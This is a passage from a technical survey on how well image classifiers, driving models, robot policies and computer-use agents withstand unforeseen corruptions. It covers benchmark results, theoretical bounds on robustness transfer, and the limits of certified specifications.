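| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

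Moderate L∞ training improved the unforeseen score, but increasing the radius beyond 8/255 lowered it. The loss of clean accuracy does not fully explain this drop, because a network trained on a large L2 ball had even lower clean accuracy, 68.3%, and an unforeseen score of 50.5. Kang and colleagues suggest that the L∞-trained networks fitted L∞ changes too closely at the expense of other kinds of change.

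In the later version of the paper, UA2 rose with the training radius, from 6.4% at 2/255 to 10.0% at 8/255. This is consistent with the 2019 result because the later experiments stopped at the radius where the earlier decline began, and used different attacks and all 1,000 classes.

### Training data from the web

All these tests depend on knowing what was in the training data. That was easy when researchers trained on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs, but LAION-400M is a largely unfiltered collection of pictures from the web. When Li and colleagues searched it for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related ideas, they easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and compression. A network trained on LAION-400M may therefore score well on ImageNet-C only because it has seen such pictures before.

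LAION-C uses mosaics, stickers and other artificial distortions that were meant to be rare even on the web. To check this, its creators compared the feature distributions of the data sets using the Fréchet inception distance, which depends on the averages and spread of the features. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. LAION-C also separated networks better. Among nine networks pretrained on LAION data, accuracy on it had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, compared with an average of about 10 on other benchmarks of this type.

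This shows that LAION-C is less familiar to the networks than ImageNet-C, but they may still have seen similar images in training. The web contains photo mosaics, collages and glitch art. Because the Fréchet distance compares whole collections, a few thousand such images among hundreds of millions would hardly affect it, yet Mintun and colleagues found that a small share of similar training examples can be enough to improve robustness. Two of the six distortions also resemble attacks in ImageNet-UA, which had been public for years. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C, but they cannot keep copies of its images out of future web collections.

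### Driving models

More recent tests apply corruptions to systems that plan or act. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter model that predicts a car's path for the next 6.4 seconds and explains its choice in words. Over 1,996 driving scenarios, its average error was 2.00 metres on clean video, 2.09 in heavy artificial fog and 2.30 under the strongest noise. Assuming that the car continues straight at its current speed gives an error of 6.32 metres.

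Individual predictions can change much more than the average error indicates. In heavy fog, 47.3% of the paths moved by more than 5 metres from the model's own clean prediction. If this distance combines all 64 points of a path, 5 metres corresponds to roughly 0.6 metres per point. The wording of the explanation changed in 33.8% of cases. Across all corruptions, the path moved by an average of 21.8 metres when the explanation changed and 4.1 metres when it did not.

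Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, asked five models questions about road scenes under glare, fog, motion blur and patches of blur on the lens. Accuracy barely changed on questions from French driving theory tests. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, scored 55.8% on clean pictures and between 53.8% and 56.4% on corrupted ones. But on questions about the objects in a scene, its accuracy fell from 42.1% to 29.5% under glare, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew.

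A stable score can mean that the model is robust to the corruption or that it hardly uses the picture. The second explanation is plausible here because driving theory questions are multiple-choice and partly answerable from general knowledge. Testing the model without the picture would help to separate the two explanations.

Fog and glare are also ordinary driving conditions, and training data from roads or the web probably include them. These tests therefore measure robustness to familiar corruptions more than to unforeseen ones.

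### Robot policies

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten robot control models in simulation under seven kinds of change. The right movements may differ when the camera or the robot starts in a different position, so the requirement is that the robot still completes the task. The table shows success rates for four of the models.

| Model | Original | Camera moved | Different starting pose | Lighting | Background |
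|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 73.0% | 67.7% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 59.1% | 80.0% |

The success rates of three of these models are within three percentage points of each other under the original conditions, but range from 4.3% to 59.7% after the camera moves.

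Rewording the instructions did comparatively little harm. When Fei and colleagues removed the instructions altogether, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks. When the instruction named a different object, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success rates dropped almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. The models were too invariant, in the sense used by Tramèr and colleagues, and in a test with only rewordings that kept the meaning, this would have looked like robustness.

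### Computer-use agents

For an AI agent that operates a computer, a corruption can be a pop-up, a changed screen resolution or a click that has no effect. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied nine such disturbances to 369 desktop tasks. The best existing agent tested, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 24.2% of tasks on a clean desktop, an average of 18.1% under the nine disturbances, and 10.3% with pop-ups. (The paper's average of 18.74% includes the clean result.) Some disturbances, such as a login screen that requires a password the agent does not have, may make a task impossible, so even a perfect agent might score lower than on a clean desktop.

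Stronger models have the same weakness. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent programs, six running on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.8, under 42 kinds of disturbance on websites and phones. The share of tasks completed fell by between 13.8% and 78.6% of its clean value, so an agent that normally completes half its tasks would complete between 43% and 11% of them. The agents also behaved less safely under disturbance. The test counted a task as completed if any of three attempts succeeded, which makes the agents look more reliable than a user would find them. But each attempt was limited to ten steps, so an agent could fail merely because it used them up closing pop-ups.

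In *AndroidReality*, Liu, Da and colleagues (2026) grouped disturbances by where they act and tested eight open-source phone agents, whose success rates fell by 13 to 36 percentage points overall. Changes to the screen's appearance, such as larger text or a rotated display, did the most consistent damage, because agents kept tapping where a button would normally have been. Dropped or delayed taps did the least damage, since agents tend to repeat an action when nothing happens. Unexpected screens, such as adverts and permission requests, lowered success rates by 2 to almost 30 points, depending on the agent.

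*AgentPerturb* (2026) altered the information given to agents and found that the tasks harmed by different disturbances overlapped more when the disturbances affected the same source, such as the user's request or the written procedure, than when they were of the same type, such as missing or redundant information. Redundant information did the most damage in one of its two collections of tasks and missing information in the other, so a ranking of disturbances from one workplace may not hold in another.

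## Whether robustness carries over from specified to unforeseen corruptions

Meeting a specification implies nothing about inputs outside it. Suppose a network $f$ meets a specification around every image in a data set, and a second classifier $f'$ agrees with $f$ on every perturbation set but gives wrong answers everywhere else. A network's scores cannot jump, so no network matches $f'$ exactly, but a large enough one can come very close. That network would get the same certificates as $f$ and the same score on any test drawn from the perturbation sets, and it would fail in all other conditions.

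The construction $f'$ is contrived, but training can produce milder versions of it by accident. The two-pixel network above behaves like one, since it tolerates every specified brightness shift but fails when the contrast is halved. Any claim that robustness carries over therefore needs a further assumption about the network or the new corruption.

### Bounding the loss over a larger set

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, stated one such assumption exactly. They considered a network trained on a source set $S(x)$ that then meets a larger target set $T(x)$, which contains all of $S(x)$. They split the network into a feature extractor $h$, which turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a classifier $g$, which turns those numbers into scores. The *variation* of $h$ over a set $N$ is

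$$V(h, N) = \mathbb{E}_{x} \max_{x_1, x_2 \in N(x)} \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert_2$$

For each image, this takes the two members of the set whose features lie farthest apart, and then averages that distance over all images.

Let $L_S$ be the average over images of the highest loss in $S(x)$, and $L_T$ the same for $T(x)$. Then

$$L_T - L_S \le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

where $\sigma$ limits how fast the scores change with the features and $\rho$ limits how fast the loss changes with the scores. The proof is short. The worst picture in $S(x)$ and the worst picture in $T(x)$ both belong to $T(x)$, so their features differ by at most the largest distance within $T(x)$. Their scores then differ by at most $\sigma$ times that distance, and their losses by at most $\rho\sigma$ times it.

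An engineer who doesn't know $T$ can't compute its variation. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an *expansion function* $s$, an increasing function with $s(0) = 0$ that satisfies

$$V(h,T) \le s\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

for every feature extractor the network design allows. It must also approach 0 as its argument does. If such a function exists, training that reduces variation over the known set also lowers the bound for the unknown one.

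For linear feature extractors, doubling the radius of an L2 ball doubles the variation, so the expansion function is $s(v) = 2v$. But no expansion function exists if some feature is constant over the source set and varies over the target set. For example, if the source is brightness shifts and the target is contrast changes, the difference between two pixels, $x_1 - x_2$, has zero variation over the source but positive variation over the target. Then $s(0)$ would have to be above 0, which the definition rules out.

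A large network can also be constant near every image in the data and vary further away, as $f'$ does. Taken literally, the assumption therefore fails for many large designs, but it may still hold for the networks that training produces. Dai and colleagues measured the variation of 315 saved versions of adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks for each of two source sets. In all four pairs of norm balls they tested, a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the target variation. This supports the assumption for norm balls but not for fog or a dirty lens.

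The bound can also be very loose, as they acknowledge. For the usual cross-entropy loss, $\rho$ is $\sqrt{2}$. If a network's scores vary by 2 over the target set, the bound allows the loss to rise by 2.8, which is more than the loss of 2.3 from guessing evenly among ten classes.

### Variation regularization

The bound is more useful as a guide to training. Dai and colleagues added the variation over the source set to the objective of adversarial training:

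$$\min_{f} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x_i)} \ell(f(x'), y_i) + \lambda \max_{x',x'' \in S(x_i)} \lVert h(x') - h(x'')\rVert_2\Big]$$

An optimiser searches each set for the image with the highest loss and for the pair of images whose features differ most. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much the second search matters, and setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary adversarial training.

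The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the last four columns, the attacker may use either the source set or the new kind of change. In the last column, the attacker may use the source set, small warps, recolouring, an L∞ ball of radius 12/255 or an L2 ball of radius 1.

| Source set | $\lambda$ | Clean | Source | L∞, 12/255 | Warps | Recolouring | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
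| L2, 0.5 | 0 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 6.4% | 0.8% | 66.5% | 0.3% |
| L2, 0.5 | 1 | 85.2% | 67.4% | 13.4% | 34.4% | 67.3% | 11.8% |
| L∞, 8/255 | 0 | 82.8% | 47.5% | 28.1% | 4.4% | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| L∞, 8/255 | 0.5 | 72.9% | 48.8% | 33.7% | 18.6% | 48.8% | 12.6% |

The penalty helped most against warps, raising accuracy from 0.8% to 34.4% for the network trained on the L2 ball. It lowered clean accuracy by 3 points for that network and by 10 points for the L∞-trained network. Even with the penalty, both networks failed on almost 90% of images when the attacker could choose among all the changes.

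The recolouring column shows why a held-out test can be uninformative. Allowing recolouring did not lower the L∞-trained networks' accuracy, so recolouring fooled them only on images on which the L∞ attack had already succeeded.

### Learning a set that nobody has described

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, asked what a learner can do without any description of the perturbation set. Their learner may consult a *perfect attack oracle*. It submits a classifier and a labelled image, and the oracle either confirms that the classifier is right on the whole set or returns a member that it gets wrong. The simplest of their algorithms works as follows:

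1. Submit the current classifier to the oracle with each training image in turn.
2. Whenever the oracle returns a counterexample, add it to the training data with its correct label and update the classifier.
3. Repeat until the classifier gets through all the images without a counterexample.

The procedure must end if the learner can make only a limited number of mistakes. Suppose examples arrive one at a time and some classifier in a class labels them all correctly. The *Littlestone dimension* of the class is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force the best possible learner to make. Montasser and colleagues proved that robust learning through the oracle is possible exactly when this dimension is finite.

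Suppose a classifier must decide whether fog is too thick to drive in, and the cutoff is one of 1,024 densities. A learner that always guesses the middle of the remaining range halves the options with each mistake, so it makes at most 10 mistakes. If the cutoff can be any real number, an opponent who chooses the examples can force unlimited mistakes. Learning from random examples is easy in both cases.

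For a neural network, the dimension is finite but the guarantee is too weak to be useful. A network with 10 million 32-bit parameters can represent at most $2^{320{,}000{,}000}$ different classifiers, so ruling out at least half of the remaining classifiers with each mistake only limits the total to 320 million mistakes.

The lower bounds matter more in practice because they show that unlimited clean data can't replace exposure to the corruption. For a class of cutoffs like those above, the number of queries must grow in proportion to the Littlestone dimension, even if the learner knows exactly how uncorrupted images are distributed.

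Montasser and colleagues also point out that whoever programs the oracle must still specify the set. They therefore studied a second setting, in which a deployed classifier is told the correct label of each picture that fools it. The Littlestone dimension then limits the total number of successful attacks, provided that some classifier in the class withstands all of them. Updating a network from its failures after deployment is roughly equivalent to this setting.

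### When the set is one of several candidates

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, by Lechner, Pathak and Urner, studies an intermediate case in which the designer knows a family of perturbation sets that includes the true one. Samples alone are not enough in general. The learner fails even with a short list of candidate sets if different candidates require different classifiers.

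Samples can be enough if the candidates are nested, such as fog up to an unknown density, and some classifier in the class makes no errors on the true set. The learner then finds the largest candidate on which some classifier makes no errors around the training images, and uses that classifier. Since the true set also allows zero errors, the chosen candidate is at least as large. (The class must also have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way.)

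The assumption of a perfect classifier is essential. Suppose classifier A fails on 10% of images at any fog density, while B fails on 5% if the density stays below 0.1 and on 30% if it can reach 0.3. The better choice depends on how thick the fog gets, which can't be learned from clean training images. Lechner and colleagues proved that learning from samples can fail in such cases, and that a perfect attack oracle makes learning possible again when the candidates are nested.

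The other remedy lets the classifier decline to answer. With several nested families, a learner can train a classifier for each one and answer only where the classifiers agree. This makes some problems solvable that are unsolvable even with the oracle. However, the scoring rule doesn't penalize declining on a corrupted picture, so a system that never answers in fog could still get a perfect score.

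### When corruptions conflict

Sometimes a classifier can be robust to either of two corruptions but not to both. For example, a picture might have one strong pixel and 100 weak ones, with values between −1 and 1. In class A, the strong pixel is 1 and each weak pixel is 0.1. In class B, the signs are reversed. Noise can shift every pixel by up to 0.2, and a speck can set any one pixel to any value in that range.

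A classifier that uses only the strong pixel withstands all the noise. One that adds up the weak pixels withstands any speck, because a speck can lower the sum for class A only from 10 to 8.9. But noise can turn a picture from class A into one with a strong pixel of 1 and weak pixels of −0.1, and a speck can turn a picture from class B into the same picture, so any classifier must get one of the two cases wrong.

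Real corruptions rarely conflict this completely, but the example shows how training on one corruption can make a network less robust to another, because the network learns to depend on evidence that the other corruption destroys.

### Training on some corruptions and testing on others

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) trained several ResNet-50 networks on a few of the ImageNet-C corruptions, applying a random corruption at a random severity to each image, and tested them on the rest. Robustness carried over in some cases, but overall the networks were robust only to the corruptions they had trained on. This fits Mintun and colleagues' account, in which training on one change helps with another only if the two affect a network in similar ways.

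How similar two corruptions are depends partly on which frequencies they change. Any image is a sum of patterns that vary slowly (low frequency) or quickly (high frequency) from one pixel to the next. A uniform brightness shift of 0.1 is the slowest possible pattern, and a checkerboard of +0.1 and −0.1 is the fastest, yet both have the same L∞ and L2 size. Averaging neighbouring pixels removes the checkerboard but not the brightness shift, so a network that learns to average becomes more robust to fine noise but not to brightness shifts. It may also get worse at handling fog and contrast changes, which mostly alter the low frequencies it now relies on.

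In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin and others observed that adversarially trained networks lose robustness to low-frequency corruptions such as contrast changes. Taori and colleagues found the same in their much larger collection of networks.

### One-way transfer between benchmarks

People who want to get forbidden pictures past a content filter use stronger changes than fog or noise. In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023) programmed 22 such changes, including overlaid icons, halftone printing and photos pasted into other scenes. They used 19 for training and held out three. A network got credit for an image only if it classified the image correctly under all three held-out changes.

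Training on the 19 changes made even small networks accurate on them, but the benefit for the three held-out changes was limited. When the researchers added the training changes one at a time, accuracy on the held-out changes rose when a new one resembled a held-out change and otherwise stayed almost the same. For example, training on perspective changes or on pasted photos helped a little with a held-out change that combines the two.

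Training on this benchmark's obfuscations improved accuracy on all eight ImageNet variants that Stimberg and colleagues tried, most of all on ImageNet-C. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. AugMix, one of the strongest methods on ImageNet-C, improved accuracy on one held-out obfuscation but had no effect on another. Adversarial training on a small L∞ ball, which can help with common corruptions, lowered accuracy on the obfuscations. A plausible reason for the asymmetry is that the obfuscations include strong versions of many simpler changes, whereas noise and blur include nothing like a pasted photo.

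### From artificial corruptions to real changes

Corruptions in use come from weather, cameras and unfamiliar scenes, not from a program. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks on both artificial changes and unmodified photographs from other collections. A more accurate network usually does better on both, so they measured *effective robustness*, which is accuracy on the new photographs minus the accuracy expected of an ordinary network with the same score on the standard test:

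$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{acc}_{\text{new}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}})$$

They obtained $\beta$ by fitting a curve to 78 networks trained without any special method for robustness.

Effective robustness to artificial corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a fresh test set collected in the same way as the original. The correlation was −0.01 for ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual scenes, but 0.61 and 0.52 for two sets of video frames. Training on JPEG compression raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on one of the video sets by 6.3 percentage points. Web video is also compressed, so this may be another case of robustness carrying over between similar corruptions.

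A method can have positive effective robustness and still not be worth using. On a test of neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks were on average 6.7 points more accurate than expected from their clean accuracy. But adversarial training had lowered their clean accuracy so much that the ResNet-50 versions were still 8.5 points less accurate on the frames than an ordinary ResNet-50.

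*The Many Faces of Robustness*, by Hendrycks and others, reached a more favourable conclusion at about the same time. It introduced ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and found that the augmentation method DeepAugment improved accuracy on it. Taori and colleagues confirmed this, measuring an effective robustness of 11.2 points for DeepAugment combined with AugMix.

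The two papers could both be right if artificial corruptions help with real changes that resemble them, and averaging over many kinds of real change hides the effect. Paintings differ from photographs in texture and colour, which augmentation also alters. The photographs in ImageNetV2 have no such alteration, so augmentation would not help with them.

The gap between artificial and real corruptions persists in recent work. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for the filters in a network's first stage whose outputs change least when an image is altered. Early in training, their method keeps the steadier half of the filters and replaces the rest with flipped or transposed copies of the filters it kept. The assumption is that filters steady under known alterations will also be steady under others.

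Across eleven combinations of network and training recipe, the method lowered the mean corruption error by an average of 3.7 points on ImageNet-C but only 1.1 points on the dissimilar corruptions of ImageNet-C-bar, where four of the eleven got slightly worse. For six networks that label every pixel of a street scene, the method raised the score by about 4 points under artificial corruptions and by less than 1 point in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. Mask2Former gained the most under artificial corruptions, 6.3 points, but its score in the real conditions fell by 0.2 points.

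### Perceptual adversarial training

A designer who can't list the corruptions can try to train on a set large enough to contain them. Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw and others introduced, uses all pictures within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. LPIPS is a learned measure that matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distance does. The method assumes that a corruption that leaves a picture looking similar will fall inside this set.

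Dai and colleagues compared this method with and without their variation penalty. The table's last two columns give accuracy against a combination of L∞, L2, warping and recolouring attacks, and against the strongest attack within an LPIPS distance of 0.5.

| LPIPS radius in training | $\lambda$ | Clean | Combined attacks | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 86.6% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.1% | 24.9% | 29.7% |
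| 1 | 0 | 71.6% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 72.5% | 28.8% | 30.8% |

Without the penalty, a network trained at radius 1 classified only 9.8% of images correctly at half that radius, so the method had not made it robust even to its own training set. In the second row, the penalty raised accuracy against warps from 5.8% to 44.9% but lowered accuracy against L∞ changes from 38.8% to 31.4%.

Dai and colleagues point out that the LPIPS set contains many of the changes the other attacks can make to an image, so those attacks are not fully unforeseen. A corruption that greatly changes an image's appearance, such as thick fog or a pasted sticker, probably lies outside the set.

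### Large-scale pretraining

Training on more varied images does not require a list of corruptions, but it relies on the data containing something similar to them. It was the main exception to the negative results of Taori and colleagues, though the gains in 2020 were small and uneven. The best network trained on extra data reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points, while another network trained on 300 million images gained no effective robustness.

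The obfuscation tests gave stronger evidence. A ResNet-200 trained on all 19 training obfuscations did clearly worse on the three held-out ones than larger pretrained networks that had never trained on any obfuscations. The networks also differed in size, design and data, so pretraining may not be the cause of the gap. When Stimberg and colleagues trained the same vision transformer with and without pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, pretraining made little difference.

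Web datasets such as LAION-400M contain many common corruptions, so a model trained on them may do well on foggy images and still fail on corruptions that are rare on the web.

### Copying a robust network's internal structure

Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, tried to pass robustness from one network to another. They trained a small teacher network on one data set with 15 kinds of corruption, then trained a student network on clean pictures from a different data set. They penalized the student when the pattern of similarities among pictures in a batch, measured at a chosen layer in each network, differed from the teacher's. The method assumes that robustness lies in this pattern and carries over to different data.

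They tested the students on clean images and on four corruptions that the teachers had not trained on: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Across nine combinations of network and data, accuracy rose by 2.7 to 5.4 points. The largest gain was for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, from 52.0% to 57.4%. Where both data sets were versions of CIFAR, the students closed about a third of the gap to networks trained directly on corrupted images.

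This is a real gain for students trained without corrupted images. But the teachers had trained on other kinds of noise and blur, so at least two of the four held-out corruptions closely resembled those in the teachers' training.

### Predicting the scene from earlier frames

A vehicle can also use earlier camera images to compensate for corrupted ones. *RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds a module to systems that turn camera images into a map of the surroundings seen from above. The module predicts the current map's features from the previous ones and the vehicle's motion, then corrects the prediction using the current, possibly corrupted images. It assumes that the scene changes predictably but makes no assumption about what the corruption looks like.

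The module was trained on fog, brightness, lost frames and two kinds of adversarial attack. The held-out corruptions were snow, darkness, noise, failed cameras and a third attack. The scores measure how well the predicted positions of vehicles overlap with the true ones, where 100 is perfect.

| Base system | Clean | Training corruptions, without / with RESBev | Held-out corruptions, without / with RESBev |
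|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 33.0 | 10.0 / 29.0 | 9.2 / 28.8 |
| SimpleBEV | 55.7 | 15.5 / 32.8 | 16.0 / 33.1 |
| GaussianLSS | 42.8 | 16.1 / 31.6 | 14.0 / 31.7 |
| BEVFormer | 46.7 | 23.4 / 38.8 | 24.6 / 39.5 |

The module helped as much with held-out corruptions as with those used in training, which none of the image-based methods achieved. Some held-out corruptions resemble training ones, as with failed cameras and lost frames, but that similarity is unlikely to explain why the module helped equally with both groups.

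A better explanation is that the module relies mostly on its prediction. With LSS, its scores were between 28.3 and 28.4 for eight of the ten corruptions, although darkness and a failed camera damage the images in very different ways. The prediction alone averaged 26.7 on the training corruptions, compared with 29.0 for the full module. The corrupted images also contribute, since the scores fell by no more than 2% over 50 consecutive corrupted frames. But the prediction can't include a car that has just pulled out of a side street, as Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge. An average over all vehicles could hide failures on those cars.

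### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation adjusts the network to the unlabelled images it receives in use. Many networks rescale their features using means and variances stored during training. The simplest form of adaptation recomputes these from the incoming images. This works if the images share a corruption that shifts the features without destroying them.

The simple fog formula is an ideal case for rescaling features with averages and spreads recomputed from the incoming pictures. At density $\theta$, fog multiplies every first-layer feature by $1-\theta$ and adds a constant. If all the pictures have the same fog, the rescaling undoes both changes. If half of them are clear, the recomputed values fit neither the clear pictures nor the foggy ones.

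Yang and colleagues tested eight adaptation methods on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. Recomputing the averages and spreads gave an accuracy of 31.5%. The best method, RMT, reached 42.2%, which rose to 44.2% when Yang and colleagues added their own filter selection. These methods receive no list of corruptions, but researchers have compared adaptation methods on ImageNet-C for years, so its corruptions are no longer unforeseen. Adaptation also changes the network, so a certificate computed before deployment no longer applies to the adapted network.

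## What a proved specification says about a system in use

A proof that a network meets a specification concerns a mathematical function and a set of pictures. To conclude from it that a camera system will cope with corruptions in use, an engineer needs four premises:

1. The specified answers are right: for every picture in the perturbation set, the required label is the correct one.
2. The set contains the corruptions that occur: whatever fog, dirt or camera movement does to a picture, the result belongs to the set.
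3. The results at the test images also hold for new images.
4. The verified network is the one that runs in the system.

Earlier sections found fault with the first two premises. The usual L∞ ball for CIFAR-10 includes pictures that people assign to another class, and a fog formula that whitens near and far objects equally leaves out real fog. Robustness often doesn't transfer to corruptions outside the set. A certified accuracy of 66% also leaves a third of the test images without any proof. The other two premises, about new images and the deployed network, can fail even when the specification is perfect.

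### From test images to new images

An engineer can estimate the share of new images that would get certificates by treating the test images as a random sample. If 66% of 10,000 test images have certificates, then about 66% of all images from the same population would get one, give or take one percentage point. With 100 test images, the margin is about nine points.

This estimate doesn't show which new images belong to the 66%. Running the verifier during use wouldn't show this either, because the perturbation set is defined around a clean original, and the camera captures only the foggy version.

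The alternative is to hope that new images fall inside sets that already have certificates. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) showed that this works badly for norm balls. On MNIST, certified neighbourhoods of the training images contained 0% of the test images. The paper criticised "data as specification", where the only stated requirement is that the network be right near certain reference images.

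Two handwritten 1s usually differ a lot somewhere along the edge of the stroke, so the L∞ distance between them is large. The largest radius in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05, far less than the distance between any two MNIST images of the same digit. A larger radius would not help. In one example, an image that the network misclassified as an 8 was 0.2 away from a training image of a 1. The test image was farther away than that, so any ball around the training image large enough to contain the test image would also contain the misclassified one.

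### Activation patterns

Geng and colleagues proposed describing a class by what happens inside the network. A ReLU unit is on if its input is positive and off otherwise. Pictures of the same class tend to turn many of the same units on and off, even when their pixels differ greatly. The method has four steps:

1. Run the network on all the training images of one class and count how often each unit is on.
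2. Choose a threshold $\delta$, such as 0.99. Mark a unit "on" if it is on for at least that share of the images, mark it "off" if it is off for at least that share, and leave all other units free.
3. The marks form the *activation pattern*. An input follows the pattern if every marked unit is in its marked state.
4. Ask a verifier to prove that the network gives the correct class to every possible input that follows the pattern.

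The smallest example is a network with six hidden units that sorts 20 points in a plane into two classes. In the table, + means on, − means off and * means free.

| Class | States of units 1 to 6 | Points | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | + − − + − + | 8 | + * − + − + |
| 0 | + + − + − + | 2 | |
| 1 | + + − − + − | 7 | * + − − + * |
| 1 | − + − − + − | 2 | |
| 1 | + + − − + + | 1 | |

Unit 4 is on in one pattern and off in the other, so no input can match both. The marks also make the proof easier, because the verifier doesn't have to consider separate on and off cases for a ReLU whose state is already fixed.

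For MNIST, the threshold determines how many images the pattern covers. These are the results for the digit 1:

| $\delta$ | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 of 1,135 (99%) | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 |

Lowering $\delta$ marks more units, so fewer images follow the pattern. At $\delta = 0.99$, the verifier Marabou proved that the network outputs 1 for every input that follows the pattern. At $\delta = 1.00$, the pattern was too loose, and Marabou could rule out only two of the nine wrong digits, even within a distance of 0.2 from one image.

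The 84% applies only to the digit 1, which varies least between writers, though it still compares well with 0%. With the same threshold, 78% of all test images follow the pattern for their own digit, and only 71% of the 8s do. On CIFAR-10, Geng and colleagues combined patterns with norm balls and proved a radius of 0.12 for three of seven images, but each proof ruled out only one of the nine wrong classes.

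In use, an activation pattern is easier to check than a ball, because one run of the network shows whether an incoming image follows the pattern, without the clean original that checking a ball would require.

### Whether a pattern inherits the network's errors

The boundaries of an activation pattern come from the network, so the proof shows only that the network's output is consistent with its hidden layers, not that the output is correct for the picture. Suppose a network has learned to recognise horses by a photographer's watermark. The pattern for horses may then consist largely of units that respond to the watermark. A watermarked picture of a lorry could follow that pattern, and a valid proof would then show that the network classifies it as a horse.

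MNIST has milder cases. At a threshold of 0.99, there were 24 instances of a test image following another digit's pattern. Geng and colleagues also show an image labelled 7 that follows a verified pattern for 1. They attribute this to the data, since such images look alike to people too. That may be true of this image, but the proof would be the same if the network were at fault.

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later made the patterns cover more inputs by removing marks that the proof does not need. The basic algorithm removes the mark from one unit at a time, runs the Marabou verifier again and leaves the mark off if the proof still succeeds. Some faster versions choose units by random sampling. Others use adversarial examples to guess which units are essential, and run the verifier only at the end.

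Geng and colleagues illustrated the gain from using patterns on a collision-avoidance network for drones, in a head-on encounter where the advice is to turn weakly left. Norm balls around three reference points covered 4.23% of the region with that advice, while a pattern learned from the same points covered 10.61%. A pattern learned from the whole region covered 26.36%. Removing unnecessary marks raised this to 32.43%, which still left about two thirds of the region without a proof. For VGG-19, a large image classifier, they could estimate minimal patterns but not verify them.

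Larger patterns make the problem of inherited errors worse, because the algorithm keeps freeing units until the network's answer could change, and the right answer may change well before that.

### Certified defences on corrupted pictures

Treating the test images as a random sample works only if new images come from the same population, and fog changes the population. In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) measured how certificates change when the images are already corrupted. They used randomized smoothing with Gaussian pixel noise, which certifies an L2 ball around the input image. They scored the results by average certified radius, counting a misclassified image as zero. They grouped the 15 standard corruptions by the frequencies they mainly affect and averaged over all five severities.

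| Pictures | CIFAR-10 radius | Change | ImageNet radius | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | | 0.600 | |
| High frequency (noise, pixelation, JPEG) | 0.435 | −6% | 0.385 | −36% |
| Middle frequency (blurs, elastic distortion) | 0.353 | −23% | 0.228 | −62% |
| Low frequency (fog, frost, snow, brightness, contrast) | 0.301 | −35% | 0.155 | −74% |

At the highest severity, the radius on CIFAR-10 fell by more than half for some methods. The score falls both when the classifier makes more mistakes and when its correct answers have smaller radii.

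The original certificates never covered fog, because even the mildest fog changes a CIFAR-10 image by 2.81 on average, about six times the average certified radius on clean images. These results therefore don't contradict the certificates, but an engineer who took a large radius on clean images as a sign of general robustness would have been wrong about fog.

Sun and colleagues attribute the weakness to the noise used in training. Smoothing needs a network that tolerates Gaussian noise, so developers add it to the training images. This noise is equally strong at all frequencies, but ordinary images are much weaker at high frequencies than at low ones. The noise therefore hides fine detail, and the network probably learns to rely on the low frequencies, which fog and contrast changes alter.

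To check that the effect was not specific to the benchmark, they added single-frequency patterns with an L2 norm of 4 to clean images. The average certified radius stayed below 0.3 for low and middle frequencies and was much larger for high frequencies. Networks built for robustness without certificates remained accurate on the low-frequency corruptions, so image difficulty alone does not explain the small radii there.

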